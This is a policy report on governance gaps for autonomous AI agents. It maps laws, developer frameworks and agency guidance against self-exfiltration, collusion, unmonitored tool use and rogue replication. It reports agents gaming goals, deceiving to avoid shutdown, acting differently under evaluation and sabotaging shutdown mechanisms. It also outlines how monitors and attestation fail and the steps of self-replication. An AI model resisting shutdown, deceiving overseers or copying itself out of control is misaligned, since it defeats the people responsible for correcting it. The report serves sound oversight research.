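# Risks from autonomous AI agents that current guidance does not address

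## AI agents and the documents meant to govern them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly plans, acts through other software and observes the result. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Organisations use agents to write and repair code, research questions, process documents and answer customers. An agent can work for hours without a person approving each step.

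Laws, model developers' safety policies, government guidance and technical standards all apply to agents. Four risks grow as agents become more autonomous. A model might copy its own weights, the learned numbers that make it work, out of its developer's control (self-exfiltration). An agent might gradually gather more money, computing power or access than its task needs over a long period (long-horizon resource acquisition). Several agents might coordinate to do something that the rules or the people they act for forbid (collusion). An agent might also use its tools without any responsible person or monitoring system noticing in time to intervene (unmonitored tool use). Harm can also occur before a model is released, while its developer is testing it or using it in-house. Many of these risks appear by name in published documents, but whether anyone has to act on them depends on whom a document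 addresses, how far its provisions extend and whether it is binding.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of software that turn it into an agent. The harness runs a loop that translates the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools and services, or helps it with memory and planning.

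The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by six national cyber security agencies, gives "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of a goal. Suppose a company gives an agent that goal. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of the tools it may use and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a plan and then, in a fixed format, a request to read the server's error log. The harness recognises the request, reads the log and adds its contents to the model's input. A single action like this, taken through outside software, is a tool call. The model then uses the log to revise its plan and requests another action, perhaps restarting a faulty program. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished, or a time limit or a person stops it.

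Reid and colleagues define an agent by this loop, so a fixed sequence of model calls does not count as one. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run loops, but each does one kind of thing, whereas a language model with the right tools can attempt almost any task that can be done through software. Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" to describe what the output looks like, without implying human understanding or intent.

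Much of what an agent can do depends on the scaffold. Some scaffolds let the model operate a computer's graphical interface. Others add memory, which matters because models tend to lose track of a task as their input grows. The harness can include approval checkpoints, where the agent waits for a person to agree before it continues. The deployer, the organisation or person that puts the agent into use, can require approval before every payment, before every tool call, or not at all.

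Some agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each one part of the task. Commercial coding agents already do this, with several sub-agents working in parallel. Each running copy keeps its own context, so ten copies of one design behave as ten agents. Someone then has to decide what each may do. Reid and colleagues say a sub-agent should generally receive only some of the permissions of the agent that started it.

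A competent agent needs a capable model as well as good software around it. Reid and colleagues credit much of the recent improvement in agents to how developers train their models, particularly their use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This helps to explain why agents do best at software engineering, where errors surface quickly, and struggle in law, where a qualified practitioner has to judge the result.

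### What changes when a model acts

A chatbot's bad advice about a server has no effect until someone follows it, but an agent with the right permissions can act on its own bad decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require reboots. The agent does well on its measurable goal but leaves the system open to attack. The possible damage from such a mistake depends on the agent's permissions, and checking the quality of the model's text, the usual safeguard for a chatbot, would come too late.

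Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information makes a similar point with more everyday examples, such as an agent that updates a customer database or makes a payment. Its *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably. This bias weakens the most obvious remedy, human approval, because a supervisor who has approved two hundred harmless requests is less likely to notice a harmful one.

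Long tasks make supervision harder still. Early errors compound over later steps, and the record a supervisor must read keeps growing. Agents also work at machine speed, so a failure can spread before anyone intervenes. Reid and colleagues conclude that oversight has to shift from human-paced escalation towards automatic guardrails. A deployer could instead require approval for every tool call, but would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

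Interactions between agents create further risks. Two agents can affect each other through a structured request, a message in ordinary language, or a file that both read and write. Reid and colleagues argue that when agents interact, testing each one separately no longer shows how the whole system will behave, and it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to any one of them. Copies of a single design share its flaws, so they can all fail in the same way at once. The deterrents that work on employees do not work on agents, since nobody can dismiss or sue an agent. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be accountable for each agent.

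It is unclear how common such encounters are. Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely built systems of deliberately connected agents, apart from coding tools that use worker agents. Companies mostly ran agents internally, where staff could check the output, or gave customer-facing agents a narrow script. These findings come from conversations in one fast-moving year, and the acknowledgements list only ten people from industry. Consumers face fewer restraints. Anyone can run agents such as OpenClaw or Hermes, which pursue open-ended requests, without a compliance department's approval. Such agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

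### How demanding a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first work out how long each task takes a human expert. For most tasks they pay skilled people to attempt it and average the times of the successful attempts. For the others they rely on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks of the task. They then run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

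p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. At t = h the chance of success is one half.

In March 2025 the time horizon of the best models was about an hour. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new set because its older one gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. At that doubling rate, the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, and would have grown almost sevenfold in the ten months between Singapore's guidance on agents, issued in January 2026, and METR's update.

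Press accounts have rounded the 27-hour figure up. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes the phrase "about a work week" to The Information, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days. That figure is also approximate because, as Faisal reports, the human times in the new set are mostly estimates.

A 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent works alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At three times human speed, a 27-hour task would take nine hours. The 50% is a success rate across tasks of a given length, and the chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running the older model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another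 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Outside analysts have checked the statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend somewhat less impressive, but it does not explain away growth above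 one hour, where difficulty rises steadily again.

A bigger reservation is that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software work, and agents do worse where success depends on judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of them good enough. Faisal also cites the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real work that agents complete 80% of the time. He found it was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

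These gaps matter a great deal for forecasting when AI will replace workers but less for governance, because even an agent that fails at its task makes tool calls while attempting it.

### Laws in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans certain uses, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring and credit, and puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act as adopted in 2024 has no separate category for agents.

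The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). For now, the Act therefore places a greater burden on developers than on the deployers who use agents.

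The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers may sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, but those that do not sign must show compliance another way.

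California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. All covered developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks, so the state can enforce their commitments but has little control over what they commit to.

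New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) follows a similar plan but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

### The developers' own policies

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what the company commits to doing alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and provides for regular public risk reports.

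OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) sorts capabilities into categories and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company tests models periodically to check whether they are approaching these levels.

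Each company writes its own policy, judges its own compliance and can change the text when it likes, so a version number is current only as of its date. SB 53 gives the state some power over the framework a large developer publishes under that law. However, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

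### Guidance and standards

Public agencies have written most directly about agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* was published in May 2026 by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (two agencies). It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, then gives advice for each stage from design to daily operation. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet they note at the start that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations were already exceeding that limit when the guide was published.

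Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 for organisations that build agents in-house or buy them from others. The ministry lists four parts: limiting the risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls throughout an agent's life, and helping end users act responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the framework, calls it a living document and reportedly moved to version 1.5 in May. The current text has a section on systemic and multi-agent risks.

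The Australian report, dated 10 August 2026, is by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid for it. The report is for deployers, policymakers and researchers, and for each failure it lists possible controls and who could apply them. It does not prescribe any of these controls or make policy recommendations, and a disclaimer states that it does not commit the government to anything.

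Older general standards apply to agents as they do to any AI system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before today's agents existed. The framework groups an organisation's work on AI risk under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST has since begun a separate standards programme for agents. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, but certification covers only the management process and does not show that any particular agent is safe.

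Two further documents adapt general practice to agents. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its 2026 Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Each of the ten entries describes a security risk, gives examples of attacks and suggests defences. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. The profile organises practices for developers and deployers of agents under NIST's four functions.

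| Document | Issuer | Date and version | Addressee | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | 2024, amended July 2026 | Developers; also deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | European Commission | July 2025 | Developers | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance |
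| SB 53 | California | In force since January 2026 | Developers | Yes |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | Developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic, as developer | Company policy |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI, as developer | Company policy |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Version 3, September 2025 | Google DeepMind, as developer | Company policy |
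| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Signals Directorate and five partners | May 2026 | Deployers and developers | No |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA, Singapore | January 2026, reportedly version 1.5 since May | Deployers | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Version 1.0, January 2023 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | First edition, December 2023 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | No, but auditors can certify compliance |
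| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Edition for 2026, December 2025 | Deployers and builders of agent software | No |
| Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile | UC Berkeley | February 2026 | Developers and deployers | No |
| *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* | Reid and colleagues, for the Australian government | August 2026 | Deployers, the state, researchers | No |

The laws now in force apply mostly to developers and were written with models rather than agents in mind. The documents about agents are largely meant for deployers and are not binding. None of the laws imposes duties on infrastructure providers as such, meaning the companies that provide the computing, payment, identity or hosting services an agent uses.

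### Who governs when agents meet

Even a deployer that follows all the guidance controls only its own agents. Reid and colleagues organize their report around this limit, distinguishing three settings by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. An insurer that processes claims with a chain of its own agents, for example, sets their goals and permissions, controls the systems they run on and can shut the whole chain down. An error can still pass from one agent to the next, but the insurer has the authority to deal with it.

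Federated governance begins when several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, such as an online marketplace with terms of participation. Each organisation governs its own agents and relies on the others, or on the marketplace operator, to govern the rest. The organisations have different interests, and none of them can inspect everyone else's agents. Fixing a problem may therefore require the operator to change the rules or the participants to agree on a change.

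In an open environment, such as the public internet, agents with many different owners interact and no central body sets the rules. An organisation has no good reason to trust an unknown agent there, so it has to contain and verify each interaction. Reid and colleagues see some hope in what they call polycentric governance, in which participants voluntarily adopt common standards and build shared infrastructure such as registries of agent identities, though nobody can compel a stranger's agent to take part.

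The risks accumulate from one setting to the next, so an open environment has all the problems of a single organisation's agents as well as its own. Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a setting through its decisions about deployment, regardless of its technical ability. Their observation about consumer agents complicates this, because a company that put a customer-service agent on its website for human visitors may now be dealing with strangers' agents without having decided to.

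## When a document counts as addressing a risk

Readers can disagree about whether the same document "addresses" a risk. A guide may mention a risk once and never return to it, and a law may require a company to prevent a risk without naming it. To make the question more precise, this report separates four levels of coverage.

### Four levels of coverage

Suppose an agent deletes the record of its own actions. A document can deal with this at four levels:

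1. It names the risk if it describes the event clearly enough for a reader to recognise it. A warning that agents may alter logs is sufficient.
2. It requires assessment if it tells someone to find out whether the event could happen with their own model or agent, for example by testing whether the agent can reach the log files.
3. It prescribes a measure if it tells someone to take a specific step that would prevent, detect or limit the event, such as keeping the logs where the agent has no write access. An instruction to "manage the risks of AI" is too general to count.
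4. It assigns a response if it identifies who must act once the event has happened, and that party has the power to do so, for example by revoking the agent's credentials. A duty to report the incident counts only if whoever receives the report can intervene.

The levels do not always build on one another. For example, a legislature could require companies to report incidents to an agency with the power to intervene, but not require any measures to prevent those incidents.

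A level describes only what a document contains. It also matters whom the document binds and whether its measures still work when the agent itself is the source of the problem. In voluntary guidance, "requires" means no more than "asks". If an agent misreports what it did, a log written by the harness, the software that carries out the agent's requests, is still useful, while the agent's own log is not.

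On the closest published scale, from Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), a document scores 0 if it leaves a risk out, 1 if it mentions the risk, 2 if it contains requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties or an oversight body back them up. The average across 21 documents and 29 risks was 0.64. After Franklin grouped the risks into eight domains, 88% of the scores were 0 or 1, and 2% were 3. Many of the 29 risks, such as job losses, have little to do with agents and pull the average down, but even the best-covered domain, alignment and control, averaged 1.04.

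On Franklin's scale, assessment and prevention both score 2, and only enforcement scores 3. Enforcement is different from response, because a regulator that fines a developer a year after an incident has enforced a rule without stopping any agent. Franklin's scores do show that a more detailed document can have less legal force. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3.

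### The "Rogue agents" paragraph

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, has a paragraph headed "Rogue agents". It describes "a single compromised agent" that spreads false information, exploits the trust of other agents or operates through hidden channels. It lists seven ways this could happen, including credential theft, supply chain tampering and identity spoofing, which it calls "attack vectors". This subject is narrower than the heading, which suggests agents that stop obeying the people who run them.

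An agent can do similar damage without an attacker. The agencies discuss this separately, under behaviour risks. They describe specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose, like the agent that disabled security updates to maximise uptime. They also warn of "strategic deception", such as an agent that misrepresents its actions to avoid being shut down. The two cases reach different levels.

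| Level | An attacker compromises the agent | The agent misbehaves with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Names the risk | Yes, under structural risks | Yes, under behaviour risks |
| Requires assessment | Threat modelling and penetration tests | Tests for specification gaming and for the ability to bypass safeguards |
| Prescribes a measure | Authenticated messages, a registry of trusted agents, proof that an agent runs unmodified code | Monitoring for goal drift, comparing stated intentions with behaviour |
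| Assigns a response | Yes, within one organisation: tested procedures to contain and recover from compromise | In part: someone is accountable for harm, but no procedure for containing it |

The guide reaches the fourth level for a compromised agent because it tells organisations to develop and test procedures for "agent compromise", and an organisation can normally stop an agent it runs. This holds only within the organisation that runs the agent. The agencies warn that compromised agents could cause large-scale misbehaviour that is hard to attribute and contain, but their main recommendation for threats that cross organisational boundaries is that organisations share information.

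For an agent that misbehaves on its own, the guide clearly meets the third level but only part of the fourth. Even a broad reading of "compromise" would not cover a misaligned agent that does harm with exactly the access its deployer intended, because the agencies use "privilege compromise" for an agent that gains more access than it needs, including through a configuration error. The agencies ask organisations to assign responsibility for adverse outcomes and to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, but they do not say who must then investigate the agent or decide whether to shut it down.

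The distinction matters in practice because some defences against attackers do nothing about a misaligned agent. One recommended measure is cryptographic attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. A misaligned agent passes this check because nobody has modified it, and it passes identity checks because its credentials are genuine. Testing is also less reassuring because, as the agencies acknowledge, agents may behave differently while someone is evaluating them.

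Other measures work in both cases because they do not depend on the agent's good intentions. The agencies recommend isolating logs so that agents cannot write to them, forbidding agents to change their own privileges, and having designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval. All of these measures are voluntary, and the guide's disclaimer describes its contents as general material that organisations should not treat as legal advice.

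### What the mapping studies counted

Several studies have tried to measure coverage across many documents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares the risk categories used by Eticas, an AI auditing company, with 18 outside frameworks. The company's auditors compared each category with each framework by hand and recorded a close match, a weaker match or none, based on the risk in the category that matched best. Security and misuse had close matches in 11 frameworks. Agentic AI had close matches in five, weaker matches in two (the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework) and none in the other 11, which include ISO/IEC 42001.

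The paper attributes this to timing, because legislatures and standards bodies take years to finish a text, but agents came into wide use in about eighteen months. It concludes that only purpose-built frameworks and IBM's catalogue of AI risks cover agents directly, and that all of these date from 2025 or later. But its table also shows a close match with AIR 2024, an academic list of 314 risk types taken from regulations and company policies. The table shows no match with the MIT AI Risk Repository, although MIT's taxonomy has a category for multi-agent risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces that category with a definition that mentions collusion.

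A more basic limitation is that the Eticas study measures how closely concepts resemble each other, so a match with a list of risks shows only that someone has named the risk. The 18 frameworks also leave out the six-agency guide, Singapore's framework and every developer's safety policy, which contain much of the detail about agents. The finding that binding instruments cover agents thinly is sound for the instruments Eticas examined, but it does not support a claim about guidance as a whole.

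In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) instead classified 116 research papers by the part of an agent system they concern and by how quickly the threat unfolds. Only 6.3% of the classifications fell among slow-developing threats to multi-agent coordination, the wider software ecosystem or governance, where Chu places the most severe dangers. One person did all the classification, and the figure measures researchers' attention rather than legal coverage.

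Chu then turns to the EU AI Act and the NIST framework and lists four gaps that "no current framework addresses":

- Nobody has to log agents' actions in enough detail to reconstruct afterwards how a harmful outcome came about.
- No rule sets a threshold above which a consequential, hard-to-reverse action needs human approval.
- No liability rules cover harm that emerges from several agents' interactions when no single action was harmful.
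- No one has to certify the security of the servers that connect agents to outside tools.

These claims are plausible about binding rules but would be wrong about guidance, since the six agencies recommend both comprehensive logging and prior human approval for high-impact actions. Chu also wrongly describes the EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose models as focused on training data and copyright. Those articles also contain the systemic-risk duties, which matter most for highly capable agents.

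The July 2026 review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence, stating that no dedicated framework for agents exists apart from Singapore's. Raji and Bashir narrowed more than 3,000 search results to 21 papers, partly by excluding anything without peer review. Governments and standards bodies do not usually publish in peer-reviewed journals, so this method was unlikely to find their guidance. OWASP's list, the Berkeley profile and the six-agency guide had all appeared by July.

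The largest mapping effort uses a language model to classify documents by the risks they cover. For *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and their partners compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 laws, standards and other texts. Multi-agent risks were among the least covered. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports the same result from a later version with about 1,000 documents. Most of the texts come from the United States, and many are proposals that never became law. The initiative also found that the model tends to count a risk as covered when a text merely contains governance language.

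### Why counting the word "agent" misleads

These studies miss general duties that apply to agents without naming them when they search for "agent", such as the systemic-risk duties that Chu missed. They also count passages that mention agents but contain no requirement or recommendation, and passages like "Rogue agents" that concern a different problem.

Writers who know that a general framework should apply can make the opposite mistake and read specific duties into it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to its risk framework, "mandates" tracking which tools an agent may use and measuring risk across all of them. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes. Someone relying on the first paper's description would think that NIST had set out a specific measure and that it was legally binding.

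### Do general duties already cover agents?

The strongest objection to saying that guidance has gaps is that good regulation deliberately avoids naming technologies. Duties to assess systemic risk, ensure robustness or keep systems under human oversight apply to new technologies as they appear, while a rule written for chatbots in 2023 would already look dated. The six agencies take a similar view of security, arguing that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should protect them within their existing cyber security frameworks.

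This argument succeeds only if general rules apply to agents and are worded to cover the harms that agents can cause. The parties with duties must also be able to work out what to do in practice and be in a position to do it.

The rules mostly apply to agents. A developer's duties for a model with systemic risk still apply when someone gives the model tools. The EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight and robustness, however, cover only high-risk systems, which the Act identifies largely by intended purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that orders office supplies would not. A general-purpose assistant might do both. Most of these duties are not yet in force.

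The wording fits less well. "Systemic risk" suits a model that could cause large-scale harm, but it hardly describes an ordinary agent that slowly overspends its budget. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised parties" to alter their use or performance. Like the "Rogue agents" paragraph, that clause is written for cases involving an attacker. Chu makes the related point that the NIST framework treats risks as separate, identifiable events, whereas an agent's behaviour can drift over hundreds of sessions with no single moment when something goes wrong.

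The argument is weakest on what people should actually do. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that an organisation can satisfy the ISO and NIST standards while its agent still lacks meaningful controls during operation. Koch proposes turning each general objective into a control with seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

In this notation, a is who acts, x is the kind of action, r is the resource affected, φ is the condition to check, δ is the decision (such as allow, deny or escalate), ε is the evidence to keep, and o is the person or team accountable. Koch applies this to an agent that buys supplies. The rule "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" becomes a check that runs whenever the agent (a) tries to create an order (x) that affects a vendor's record (r). The software allows the order if the vendor is on the approved list (φ) and refuses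 it otherwise (δ). It keeps a signed record of the decision (ε), and the procurement department is accountable for the rule (o).

A rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval converts just as easily, but a requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly does not, because no simple test before each action can settle what is fair. Koch assigns that requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. Someone therefore still has to turn general duties into precise rules where possible and exercise judgment over the rest. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) gives examples of what the standards leave open, including where to check an approval threshold and how to block an unsafe tool call. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) still made the same criticism in October.

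Koch relied on public summaries of the ISO standards rather than a clause-by-clause reading, so his account does not prove what they omit. Defenders of general duties can also reply that turning those duties into specific checks is the deployer's job, and that a regulator who specified every check would soon get some wrong. This is fair when the deployer has the necessary expertise and a regulator can judge the result. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, leaves much to the deployer. Chu observes that, for an agent carrying out a 30-step plan, the article does not specify which steps need a person's attention or whether irreversible steps need more of it. European standards bodies are drafting technical specifications for high-risk systems, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues expect these to focus on procedures for assessing compliance.

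General wording also cannot impose a duty on parties the law does not cover. For example, a developer may have to reduce a risk that only the deployer can see, while the hosting or payment company that could cut the agent off may have no duty to do so.

Given this objection, it is wrong to say that the law ignores agents. General duties often bring a document to the second level of coverage, and for developers of the most capable models those duties are legally binding. General duties seldom reach the third level unless another document supplies the measure, and they reach the fourth only if the law gives a duty to someone who can stop the agent.

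### Measures that need the agent's cooperation

Specific measures have their own weakness. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address".

The critique challenges three of the profile's recommendations. The first is checkpoints at which a person reviews the agent's work after a certain time, a certain number of calls to other software, or a request outside the agent's permitted scope. Stanford Law School objects that the important decisions may come before a review is triggered. The second is emergency shutdown, although the profile itself cites evidence that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 out of 100 tests. The third is fixed permissions for agents that keep selecting new tools and delegating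 new tasks. A rival catalogue of 48 controls, by the same author as the critique, includes human approval before sensitive actions and filters that compare each action with an approved list.

The best reply to the critique is that where a control operates determines whether it depends on the agent's cooperation. An agent makes each tool call as a separate request that the harness can refuse, which counters the critique's claim that agents do not work in discrete steps at which a person could intervene. A harness that counts the calls and stops at 50 does not need the agent's cooperation. Fixed permissions work the same way when the outside service enforces them. The profile also treats agents as untrusted and calls for safeguards against circumventing shutdown, as the critique acknowledges. The rival controls share the problem of fixed limits, because they also need somebody to define risky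 actions and approved boundaries in advance.

Part of the criticism still holds. A limit of 50 calls does not prevent a disastrous third call, so dangerous actions need approval beforehand, as the six agencies recommend. Some of the agencies' advice does rely on the agent's cooperation, such as configuring agents to stop and consult a person when they are uncertain. An agent that is confidently wrong, or that hides its uncertainty, will not stop. Controls that operate outside the agent can also fail. Koch cites a system for screening tool calls that reduced harmful calls by 65% on average under attack, which leaves about a third.

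The critique is most persuasive about shutdown. Stopping an agent does not stop the sub-agents it has already started, especially if it has given them access keys. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners partly address this by recommending that delegated permissions expire and that organisations record who granted them. Sub-agents would then lose their access even if nobody tracked them down. But expiry works only for permissions that the deployer controls, and would not stop a copy running on someone else's computers with its own credentials.

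## Agents that copy themselves out of their developer's control

A copy of an AI agent could end up outside its deployer's control in several ways. These call for different defences, but people often discuss them publicly as if they were the same.

### Theft, self-exfiltration and copying without the weights

A spy, a criminal or an employee can steal a model's weights. The model plays no part in the theft, since its weights are only a very large file. Developers address this risk with ordinary information security. They limit who can access the file, vet their staff and watch for large transfers.

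In self-exfiltration, a model makes the tool calls that copy its own weights. The developer then has to guard against a program running on its own systems, often with permission to write and execute code. Limits on outgoing traffic help, unlike staff vetting, because they apply to any transfer regardless of who or what started it.

An agent can also start copies of itself without having the weights. Most agents use a model through a rented service, with the harness sending text to the model company's computers and receiving text back. According to *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, an OpenClaw agent consists of free software plus about 50 kilobytes of text files that make it unique. The weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much. An agent can therefore replicate if it can rent a server and upload these files,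 and its user may ask it to. This becomes a problem when the user stops paying attention or the copy moves somewhere the user cannot reach.

When copies of an agent rely on a model that a company runs as a rented service, the company can stop them all. For this reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) mainly tested models with downloadable weights in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They note that if OpenAI shut down the server behind one of its models, an agent using that model and the agent's replica would both stop.

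Any of these events could lead to rogue replication, in which a self-sustaining population of AI copies obtains computing power and avoids shutdown without anyone's authorisation. It can also begin without theft or escape if someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and deliberately or carelessly sets it running.

### What a self-sustaining population would need

METR described rogue replication as a threat model in November 2024. To replicate, an agent first needs a working copy of a model, or access to one. It then needs computers to run further copies. A capable model requires servers with specialised chips, which cost money, so the agent needs an income, whether from work, trading or fraud. The copies must also recover from failures, replace lost accounts and evade anyone who tries to remove them. METR saw no decisive barrier that would keep the population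 of copies small.

The chance of completing the whole sequence is a product:

P = p(copy) × p(computing) × p(payment) × p(persistence)

Each factor is the chance that the agent completes that step, given that it completed the earlier ones. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each step completes all four about 13% of the time, so scores on separate steps overstate its overall ability. But an agent can retry a failed step, and after one complete success, two agents are trying.

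### What the experiments found

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, separately tests the steps an agent would need to complete to copy itself. Its 20 evaluations include passing the identity checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the 20 over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% in summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing.

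In early 2025, Pan and colleagues tested a complete copying task. They gave 32 models the same simple harness and told each one to replicate onto a machine within its reach. An attempt counted as a success only if a separate copy with the same functions as the original was running and answering queries. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded in at least one of ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The result was surprising because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models could complete only a few of the relevant subtasks. But the test left out much of the difficulty, because the agent did not have to find or pay for the second machine, and no owner was trying to remove the copy.

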